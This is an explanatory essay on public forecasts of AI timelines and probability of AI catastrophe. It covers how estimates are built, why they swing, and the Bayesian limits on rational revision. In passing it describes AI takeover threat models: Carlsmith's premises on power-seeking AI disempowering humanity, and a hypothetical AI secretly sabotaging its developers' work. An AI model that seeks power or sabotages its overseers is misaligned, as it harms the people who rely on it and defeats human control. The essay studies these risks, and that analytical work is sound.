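# Public forecasts of AI progress and AI catastrophe, and what sharp revisions show about their reliability

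## What public AI forecasters publish

Researchers, research groups, survey panels and online platforms publish forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach certain levels of ability and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Some of these forecasts change a lot in a short time. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, heads the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress, and he expected faster progress than any of the group's other authors. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought such a system would likely arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately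 slowed the work down.

Eli Lifland's own even-odds date had been about 2030, according to a post of his reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). The shift extended beyond one group. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that people who fear a rogue superintelligence used to place the worst of it perhaps a decade away and now speak of the next few years, though talk of disaster within months remained an outlier even among them. These changes matter because people plan around the dates. Mowshowitz told his readers to distrust any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally any plan that fails if the crucial events come later.

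Critics say swings this large show that the forecasts were worth little from the start. Defenders reply that forecasters should revise their estimates when evidence surprises them, and by a lot if the surprise is large. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that speeds up the building of better AI), Zvi partly agreed with both sides, writing that a major update that month was probably wise but showed that the earlier estimate had been a mistake.

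### Dates and probabilities of catastrophe

AI forecasters publish dates for capabilities, called "timelines", and probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe, called "p(doom)". Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at the AI company Anthropic, gave both in one interview. According to People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027*, he expected broadly superhuman AI in about 1.3 years, or around the end of 2027, and put the risk that AI ultimately causes human extinction at about 20%.

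The two numbers are linked because most of the disasters that worry forecasters require an AI far more capable than today's, and because an earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 and, if it does, a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe by that year. The overall chance of such a catastrophe is 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%. If new evidence raises the 40% to 80% and the 25% stays the same, the overall chance doubles to 20%. But a forecaster who already thought superhuman AI was nearly certain to arrive eventually has little reason to change their estimate of whether AI will *ever* cause a catastrophe, unless having less time to prepare makes one more likely.

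The probability can also change while the date stays the same. A reader commenting on Isaac King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) pointed out that the chance of catastrophe might be much lower under effective global AI regulation than if people do nothing. A government that passed such rules could therefore lower a forecaster's p(doom) without changing what is technically possible by 2030.

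In *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He separately estimates the gap between AGI and a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that this gap is under three years, 50% under ten and 75% under fifty. The two estimates together do not amount to a p(doom), because they do not include the probability that an AI would want to eliminate humans.

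Dates need as much care as probabilities because they can refer to different events, which could be years apart. Zvi lists several events that people may mean when they talk about timelines, including an AI system with some particular ability, an effect on the physical world, the point when humans drop out of AI research, a visible takeover by AI, and the death of everyone. The AI Futures Project alone forecasts several milestones, including the superhuman AI researcher and "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

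In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had been unclear about whether its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but some authors had explicitly assumed that they did not. The forecasts now assume that work goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a treaty that halted AI development next year would delay the technology without proving them wrong.

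### Credences, medians and scores

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim at a given time. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 30% should regard 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains.

A single credence is of limited use for forecasting when a technology will arrive. The forecaster needs a probability distribution, which spreads 100% across every possible year and "never". Here is an invented distribution for an AI milestone, as seen from the end of 2026.

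| Arrival | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 11% | 33% |
| 2030 | 9% | 42% |
| 2031 | 7% | 49% |
| 2032 | 5% | 54% |
| 2033–2040 | 20% | 74% |
| After 2040, or never | 26% | – |

The modal year is the year the forecaster thinks most likely, here 2028, with 14%. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone has been reached. Here it falls early in 2032, since the probabilities through the end of 2031 add up to 49%. The same forecast therefore yields two headline years, about four years apart. A newspaper could correctly report that the forecaster's most likely year is 2028, even though the forecaster sees a 78% chance that the milestone won't be reached by the end of that year.

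The median is later than the peak because AI cannot arrive earlier than now but could arrive decades later, which gives the distribution a long tail of late dates. If a forecast gives any probability to AI never arriving, it has no finite average. Kokotajlo's real forecast for TED-AI, made earlier in 2026, had this lopsided shape. It peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he left at least a tenth of the probability for dates after 2050.

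Many readers took the title of *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI acceleration that Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025, as the date the group expected. That year had been Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, but by publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The authors still thought 2027 was close to the most likely course of events.

Calibration and the Brier score are two measures of how good a forecaster is. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecasts imply. For example, about ten of every fifty events given a 20% chance should happen. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The Brier score also reflects how well forecasts distinguish events that happen from those that do not. It is the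 squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Both measures require known outcomes, which makes them hard to apply to forecasts of catastrophe. In the Financial Times in September 2026, Tim Harford described how the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock dealt with experts' vague forecasts by tying them to objective measures, setting deadlines and waiting. Harford noted that waiting is not a wholly satisfactory method when the prediction is that all humans will die.

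### Who publishes, and how often

Individuals publish forecasts when something prompts them. Alexander wrote his opinions down after someone misread them, and Lin gave his in an interview. Between such occasions, a published estimate may go unchanged for years, whether or not the forecaster still believes it. Lists compiled in the autumn of 2026 still include old estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from two prominent AI researchers, beside figures only weeks old. Yoshua Bengio's 20% dates from July 2023, and Yann LeCun's figure of below 0.01% dates from April 2024. Anyone studying how one person's beliefs change usually has two or three published estimates and no record of what happened in between.

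Modelling groups' forecasts are easier to trace because the groups write down an explicit calculation, choose its inputs and rerun it as data come in. The main example here is the AI Futures Project, whose members include Kokotajlo and Lifland. In April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described Lifland as a superforecaster (a person selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) who ranked first in the forecasting initiative of RAND, an American research institute. The group aims to publish regular updates and does so about once a quarter. It posted in December 2025 and in April, August and November 2026; the August post was the second-quarter update, delayed by other work.

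The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates later as well as earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. The subtitle of the April update on the project's blog was "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

Such a group's published forecasts are still partly personal judgment. For August, the authors gave both the model's results and each author's "all-things-considered" view, which adjusts for what the model leaves out. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident about the Automated Coder, an AI so capable at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that he put the chance of its arrival by January 2030 at 60%, compared with the model's 70%, and by January 2035 at 80%, compared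 with the model's nearly 90%.

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey asked for the probability that AI would lead to human extinction, or to a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5%, but a minority of high answers raised the mean to 14.4%. Surveys on this scale appear once a year at best. A small panel of superforecasters is quicker, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that one costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

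Open platforms publish forecasts continuously. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, members of the public enter probabilities and the site displays a running summary. On prediction markets, people bet money and the price serves as the forecast. Alexander complains that both cover only a small sample of general-interest questions and attract disputes over the exact rules for what counts as a "yes".

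Automated forecasters are new to the field. According to Astral Codex Ten, specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and users can question them at any time. Tetlock is part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project whose AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI-caused disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. Harford reports that they put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The project includes the smaller disasters because people can observe them, and they may provide some information about the larger ones.

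How often a forecast is updated affects what its revisions look like. The same change may appear as a hundred small steps on a platform but as one large step in a quarterly update, and a yearly survey can miss a rise and fall that happens between rounds.

### Where p(doom) came from, and what people mean by it

P(doom), where "p" stands for probability, usually means how likely a person thinks it is that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. L'Express, a French-language newspaper in Canada, follows the New York Times in tracing the term to a Boston programmer in 2009. It says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, later popularised it. The programmer was probably Tim Tyler, in a comment on the online forum LessWrong. The term spread widely in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and several eminent AI scientists began to warn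 publicly of the dangers.

The term p(doom) reached the general public without a fixed meaning. King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several possible meanings, including the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die shortly afterwards *if* someone builds AGI, or if someone builds superintelligence. Some people also include nuclear war and climate change. The arguments that matter differ between versions. Whether AI will kill us within ten years depends heavily on how soon it becomes capable enough, whereas a forecast that assumes superintelligence depends mostly on whether anyone can control it.

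Forecasts differ in the event they predict as well as the deadline. A commenter on King's essay imagines Alice and Bob, who both think it very likely that humanity will lose power to AI but don't worry much about AI killing everyone. Alice reports 90% because she counts the loss of power as doom, while Bob reports 5% because he counts only extinction. Their numbers differ by a factor of eighteen, although they hardly disagree on the facts. The same ambiguity came up when Lifland wrote in November that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. In an exchange that Zvi reprinted, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for total extinction and others for something like gradual disempowerment.

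Forecasts with similar numbers can also describe very different risks. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. A second person might say "10%" but mean the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses power this century if superintelligence is built. If this person thinks superintelligence is 60% likely this century and expects extinction in a third of those outcomes, the chance they give to extinction from superintelligence is 0.10 × 0.60 × ⅓, or 2%, spread over seven decades or more.

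One person can also give more than one estimate. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said his independent impression of the probability of AI catastrophe was more than 50%, but gave 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account. A reporter could quote either figure accurately. Hinton has since told the BBC that 10% is "not unreasonable", and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

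## How a probability of catastrophe is put together

Forecasters reach a probability of AI catastrophe in several ways. Some look at past events that resemble it and ask how often they ended badly. Some break the path to disaster into steps, estimate the chance of each and multiply. Many weigh the arguments they know and name a figure that seems right. They may then move that figure towards other people's estimates, as Hinton did when he went from more than 50% to 10–20%. All these methods involve choices that the evidence does little to settle, and a different choice can change the answer severalfold even if nothing in the world has changed.

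### Comparison with past events

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Forecasters call such a set of past cases a reference class. For car insurance, the choice of class matters little. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, suggests that a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate.

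Nobody has a record of species that built superintelligent AI, so forecasters have to use other reference classes. They have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, accidents that killed many people, and the many failed predictions that the world was about to end.

The choice of which past cases to count can change the estimate enormously. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that the next case will be a "hit" at (past hits + 1) ÷ (past cases + 2). Suppose a forecaster counts 100 prophecies of doom, all of them wrong. The rule gives 1/102, or about 1%. Another forecaster counts only the times when leading experts warned that inventions in their own field might wipe out humanity, and finds one earlier case, nuclear weapons. The rule now gives 1/3, or 33%, even if the two forecasters agree about everything to do with AI.

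A record with no human extinctions is also less reassuring than it seems. If humanity had died out earlier, there would be no forecasters now, so every forecaster who checks the record will find no extinctions.

Philip Tetlock has argued that even events that seem unique belong to some useful class of events. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, for example, forecasters could look at how often negotiations fail or how often countries withdraw from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction by AI is far less like anything in the past. They argue that the main uncertainties are whether people can build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it, and that the extinction of other species is not evidence about either.

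### Carlsmith's six premises

In the much-discussed paper *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used a chain of steps to estimate how likely AI systems were to seize power from humanity by 2070. He had in mind systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.

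Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and the probability of each is conditional on all the earlier ones being true. The table shows his probabilities, a variant that adds ten percentage points to each (capped at 100%), and the median answers of a group of superforecasters. Carlsmith later published those medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Ten points higher | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
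|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 50% | 5% |
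| This is an existential catastrophe, destroying most of what humanity's future could be worth | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **13%** | **0.2%** |

With Carlsmith's values, the chance that people can build these systems and have strong reasons to do so is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%. The chance that both are true and the systems are also hard to make safe is 21%. The chance that all this leads to at least a trillion dollars of damage is about 14%, and the chance that it leads to catastrophe is about 5%.

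Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each premise multiplies the total by about two and a half, to about one in eight. Subtracting ten points from each lowers the total to 1.6%, or about one in sixty. Few people could explain why a premise deserves 40% and not 50%, yet differences of that size, all in the same direction, produce this range. Changes to the lowest premises matter most. Raising a premise from 40% to 50% increases the total by a quarter, while raising one from 80% to 90% increases it by an eighth.

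When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he was thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note putting it above 10%, at least double his figure from a year earlier. He did not give new values for the premises, but raising each by about seven percentage points would have been enough to reach 10%.

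The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument, giving a 42% chance that dangerous systems would be possible, tempting and hard to make safe, compared with his 21%. But they thought people would probably contain the damage, and their values for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. Part of that gap concerns ethics. Carlsmith thinks it is largely a philosophical question whether losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe for humans, and he saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it.

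When the superforecasters estimated the whole argument directly, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. This need not be a mistake. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 10% and 90%, a second gives them 90% and 10%, and a third gives both 20%. Their products are 9%, 9% and 4%, with a median of 9%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and the product of those medians is only 4%. Multiplying a group's median estimates for each step can therefore produce a figure that few members of the group hold.

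Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on such distant questions, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. Other reviewers of his report had disagreed even more widely, with overall estimates ranging from about one in five million to more than 77%. Lifland estimated 30% and Kokotajlo 65%, several years before their forecasts of dates became front-page news.

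### Does multiplication bias the answer?

Yudkowsky has criticised estimates of this kind for what he calls the "multiple stage fallacy". He argues that people hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so the more steps an argument has, the less likely its conclusion will appear. For example, ten steps at 90% each multiply to about 35%.

People may also forget to assume the earlier premises when they estimate the later ones. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, then testing, regulation and early warnings have all failed to prevent it, and forecasters should be less confident that the same defences will work next time.

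Carlsmith accepted that both biases were possible. He also said that catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false, and that he might add a percentage point or two for that. As a check, he rewrote the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, although he admitted he had grown used to thinking in terms of six. In the online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he argued that a single overall guess has a drawback too, because it can hide how many things must go wrong.

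In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland objected that Carlsmith had broken down the ways to reach catastrophe rather than the ways to reach lasting safety, and that this might push everyone's estimates too low. If four things must all go wrong for humanity to lose control, and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance, the risk is 41%. If four things must all go right for humanity to keep control, also at 80% each, the risk is 59%. A cautious forecaster who tends to give each step 80% will therefore estimate a higher risk in the second case.

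A reader in the same discussion made the related point that a 5% chance of disaster by 2070 means a 95% chance of no such disaster, which the reader thought far too confident. For this reason, Carlsmith included versions of his argument that estimate the chance of survival instead, and these also imply an answer of about 95%. This agreement confirms that his numbers are consistent, but he chose them to be consistent, so it is not much evidence that they are right.

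### Direct judgement, and deference to other people

Most public estimates come without a calculation. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Hubinger gave his ten-year estimate in a post on X about a colleague's resignation. The Irish Times later reported a more than 10% chance by 2030, which seems to combine his number with the resigning colleague's remark that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

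The weight a forecaster gives to other people's opinions can matter more than anything the forecaster believes about AI. One blogger published a full calculation in 2025 and another in 2026. The first began with eleven reasons why AI might not doom humanity, such as AGI being far off or developers having a safe process. Multiplying the chances that each would fail gave a 37.5% chance of doom. The blogger then cut this to 3.38% because past prophecies of doom had failed, superforecasters gave much lower figures, and the developers and officials who knew most about AI did not seem alarmed.

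A year later, the blogger's own estimate had risen only modestly, to 42.2%, but the published figure had gone up fivefold, to 17.42%. The blogger had decided that the old prophecies and the silence of insiders deserved no weight after all. Only the superforecasters still counted. Their median chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88%, and the blogger gave it a weight of 60%:

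0.60 × 0.88% + 0.40 × 42.22% = 17.42%

If the blogger had kept the first year's discount, the answer would have been about 4%, so almost all of the increase came from a change in whom the blogger trusted.

The two decimal places are misleading, as the blogger more or less acknowledged by calling the 60% weight largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% would have given 9%. Averaging the log odds with the same 60% weight, another common method, would have given about 5%.

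### Noah Smith's tenfold rise

Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, raised his estimate in March 2026 because he had started thinking about a different kind of disaster. He explained the change on Liron Shapira's interview show Doom Debates, in the episode *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*

In December 2025 Smith had told Shapira that the chance of total extinction was 0.1%. His new figure of roughly 10% was about a hundred times as high, but it also covered the collapse of civilisation. Smith said his earlier figure for collapse would have been "maybe" 1%, which makes the rise tenfold for roughly the same event. He gave that 1% only in hindsight, so nobody can check it against what he thought at the time.

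Smith had previously considered a "god", a superintelligence with strange goals of its own. He had seen little reason for it to kill everyone, and his opinion on that hardly changed. He now also considered a "genie", an extremely capable AI that has no stable aims of its own and does what people ask. His main worry was that someone would use one to design a virus that spreads for a long time without symptoms and then kills 90% of those it infects.

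Smith had some new evidence, because he had seen what AI agents could do. But he also said he had concentrated on the cases that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had told him to think about, and had neglected more realistic ones. To that extent, his old estimate was too low for a reason unrelated to the events of the winter. Carlsmith's 5% would not have helped him, because it covers only AI that seeks power against human wishes. It excludes AI that helps people do harm, as in Smith's plague scenario.

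Smith arrived at the 10% figure by starting with several leading chatbots. They initially gave about 1.5%, and by his own account he "badgered" them with further considerations until they gave 10%. He then looked at the 2023 survey of AI researchers, saw one cluster of answers near zero and another near 10%, and decided that people should act as though the second group was right.

These two sources were probably not independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the survey's question. It warns that their answers probably reflect their training data, including published polls of experts. Smith may have used the same opinion twice, once from the surveyed researchers and once from models trained on reports of their views.

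### What surveys and panels report

AI Impacts repeated its survey of AI researchers in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The median probability given for extinction or a comparable loss of power was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

The spread of answers matters more than either average. The commentator Richard Hanania notes that the middle half ran from 1% to 25%, and that some respondents answered 100%. He concludes that a non-expert can learn little from a field that cannot agree. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), that share had ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the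 wording.

AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% of them replied. The survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts on its own panel a narrower question: how likely is AI to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years? The experts answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, giving estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

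| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A forecaster can use these figures to turn a belief about the speed of AI into a probability of catastrophe. For simplicity, suppose the two scenarios are the only ones possible. Someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance should put the risk by 2100 at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. If new evidence convinces them that rapid progress is 75% likely, their estimate should double to 8%.

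The panel's 10% and the AI researchers' 10% are probabilities of different events. The panel would count a plague that killed a billion people, even if society then recovered, but not a bloodless and permanent takeover by AI. Of the two, AI Impacts would count only the takeover.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a 2026 summit of leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. People who choose a career in preventing a disaster usually think it fairly likely, and working among others who agree may make them more confident. Carlsmith raised this worry about himself, since he discussed AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues who shared his concern.

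The deadline can also make a disagreement look larger than it is. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that a worried group and a sceptical group disagreed less when they considered longer periods.

### What forecasters assume about regulation

A forecast of catastrophe is partly a forecast of what governments and companies will do to prevent one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to 2030. The experts thought 18 of the 24 would have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if people carried on as usual. They thought only five would if people took practical measures to reduce the risks.

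Few surveys state the assumption so clearly. The organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience a version of the AI Impacts question with the word "unimpeded" added in brackets. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. Much of that gap must come from who attends an event about AI risk, but the added word probably contributed.

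Carlsmith's argument also includes a forecast of regulation, although none of his premises mentions it. He gave a 35% chance that AI systems would not do a trillion dollars of damage, partly because he expected early accidents to prompt a response. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagreed with each other about such a response. Some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

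One of Hanania's readers pointed out that forecasters may be calm because they expect governments to step in. A government that treats their calm as a reason to do nothing has then misread them. Suppose the risk is 20% without regulation and 2% with it, and a forecaster thinks regulation is 80% likely. The published figure is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20%, or 5.6%. If the government finds 5.6% tolerable and drops the regulation, the risk becomes 20%. The forecaster will then have to more than triple the published figure, and some people will call the first one a serious mistake.

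### Can any of these numbers justify a policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability of catastrophe has no authority of its own. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for evidence. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, especially when the restriction hurts some more than others. A ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, for instance, would hurt the companies and researchers who rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor first made this argument in 2024 and reposted it in October 2026, saying that the latest estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

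Narayanan and Kapoor see only past cases, a reliable theory, or somebody's personal judgement as ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is sound. Past cases don't help here because there is no good reference class. Theory works for asteroids, because astronomers can combine the record of past impacts with well-understood physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how societies and superintelligent machines would behave. Each number in Carlsmith's chain of premises is a judgement, though the chain may look like a deduction from theory. No one has shown that personal judgements of extinction risk are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that p(doom) makes vague fears seem more precise than they are.

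The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who works on the ethics of AI, draws a similar lesson from the spread of estimates. In her book *Prophecy*, she compares a group of nine forecasters, who gave a 30.5% chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200, with the superforecasters in a 2022 tournament, who gave a 0.38% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. She writes that predictions vary so widely because we are clueless. The two groups answered different questions, with deadlines a century apart, but that seems unlikely to explain an eightyfold gap.

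Carlsmith defends stating probabilities on the grounds that people act on guesses about the future whether or not they put numbers on them. A government that leaves AI alone is acting as though the risk is small enough to ignore. Saying "5%" at least lets others see the guess and dispute it, whereas "a significant risk" could mean almost anything. The comparison with the superforecasters supports him, because it showed that the two sides disagreed mostly about containing the damage and hardly at all about whether the technology was coming. But Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments citing the resulting probabilities as a reason to act. They accept forecasting as research, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

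Another of Hanania's readers offers a better reply to that complaint. Whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%, a government should make a serious effort to reduce it to far less, so it doesn't need to know which figure is right. This argument works as long as nearly every reasonable estimate is high enough to justify the cost. It is less convincing if the true figure could be 0.2%, or one in five million, and the proposed policy is expensive. It also doesn't distinguish AI from an alien invasion, because anyone can invent a 2% risk. The difference is that AI risk has evidence for the individual steps, such as how capable the systems are and whether their developers can control them. A government can present that evidence to the public without multiplying the probabilities of the steps together.

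People can doubt p(doom) without becoming complacent about AI, as Véliz does. She thinks the forecasts are close to worthless and that panic over them does harm. But she also objects that the people who would bear most of the risk from AI don't make the decisions about it. That is a case for public control of the technology, whatever the probability of catastrophe.

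## How far and how often a coherent probability should move

There is no long record of outcomes to test a p(doom) against, but anyone can check whether a forecaster's successive estimates are consistent with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives. A forecaster who follows the rule is coherent, though not necessarily right. Coherent forecasters may make large revisions, change their estimates every week or move in one direction for years. But they cannot expect their p(doom) next year to be higher, on average, than it is today.

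### Today's credence is the average of tomorrow's

A forecaster might give an AI catastrophe a 10% chance and watch for a warning sign, such as an AI system secretly sabotaging its developers' work. The forecaster thinks the sign has a 90% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if not. Out of 100 equally likely futures, the sign appears in nine of the ten that end in catastrophe and nine of the 90 that don't.

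If the sign appears, the forecaster must be in one of those 18 futures. Half of them end badly, so the credence should rise to 50%. If the sign does not appear, 82 futures remain and only one ends badly, so the credence should fall to 1.2%. The average of the two possible credences, weighted by their chances, is the one the forecaster started with:

0.18 × 50% + 0.82 × 1.2% = 9% + 1% = 10%

This works for any choice of numbers. Write C for the catastrophe and S for the sign. Bayes' rule gives the new credence if the sign appears:

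P(C given S) = P(S given C) × P(C) ÷ P(S)

Multiplying both sides by P(S), and doing the same for the case without the sign, gives two equations:

P(S) × P(C given S) = P(S given C) × P(C)

P(no S) × P(C given no S) = P(no S given C) × P(C)

The left-hand sides add up to the expected value of tomorrow's credence. The sign must either appear or not, so P(S given C) and P(no S given C) add up to 1, and the right-hand sides add up to P(C), which is today's credence.

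Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale if its expected next value equals its present value, whatever has happened so far. MIT's course notes *Martingales, risk neutral probability, and Black-Scholes option pricing* give the example of a rational fan's minute-by-minute probability that a basketball team will win. They also explain why share prices should behave in roughly this way. If a share costs $50 and investors expect it to be worth $60 tomorrow, they will buy it until it costs about $60 today. Similarly, a forecaster who expects to give a probability of 20% next year, on average, should already give 20% now.

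The average change is zero, but a rise and a fall need not be equally likely. The forecaster waiting for the warning sign is 82% sure that their credence will fall. But a fall would be less than nine points, and a rise would be 40 points.

The proof assumes a forecaster who has listed every relevant event in advance and given each combination of them a probability, as Aldous (2013) notes in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*. Nobody forecasts elections that way, let alone AI. Aldous therefore treats the idea that prediction-market prices form a martingale as a hypothesis to test against data.

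### How much movement to expect

Bayes' rule also limits how much a coherent forecaster should expect to change a credence in total. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare belief movement with uncertainty reduction. Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes in a credence over a period. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the credence. It is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and is zero at 0% and 100%. Uncertainty reduction is the fall in uncertainty from the start of the period to the end.

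Augenblick and Rabin prove that a coherent forecaster's expected movement equals the expected reduction in their uncertainty. So people should change their minds a lot only if, on average, they are learning a lot. The table applies this result to the warning sign.

| | Chance | New credence | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sign appears | 18% | 50% | 0.160 | −0.160 |
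| The sign does not appear | 82% | 1.2% | 0.008 | 0.078 |
| **Average** | | **10%** | **0.035** | **0.035** |

The reduction is negative if the sign appears because the forecaster, who had been fairly confident of safety, no longer knows what to expect.

If a credence moves from p to p′, the movement minus the uncertainty reduction is (2p − 1)(p − p′). The forecaster already knows p, and p′ equals p on average, so this difference is zero on average. The same is true of every later step, so average movement equals average uncertainty reduction over any series of steps.

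No uncertainty remains once the answer to a question is known, so the expected total movement of a credence equals its initial uncertainty. Suppose someone starts with a 25% credence that two coin tosses will both come up heads. If the first toss is tails, the credence drops to zero, a movement of 0.0625. If it is heads, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

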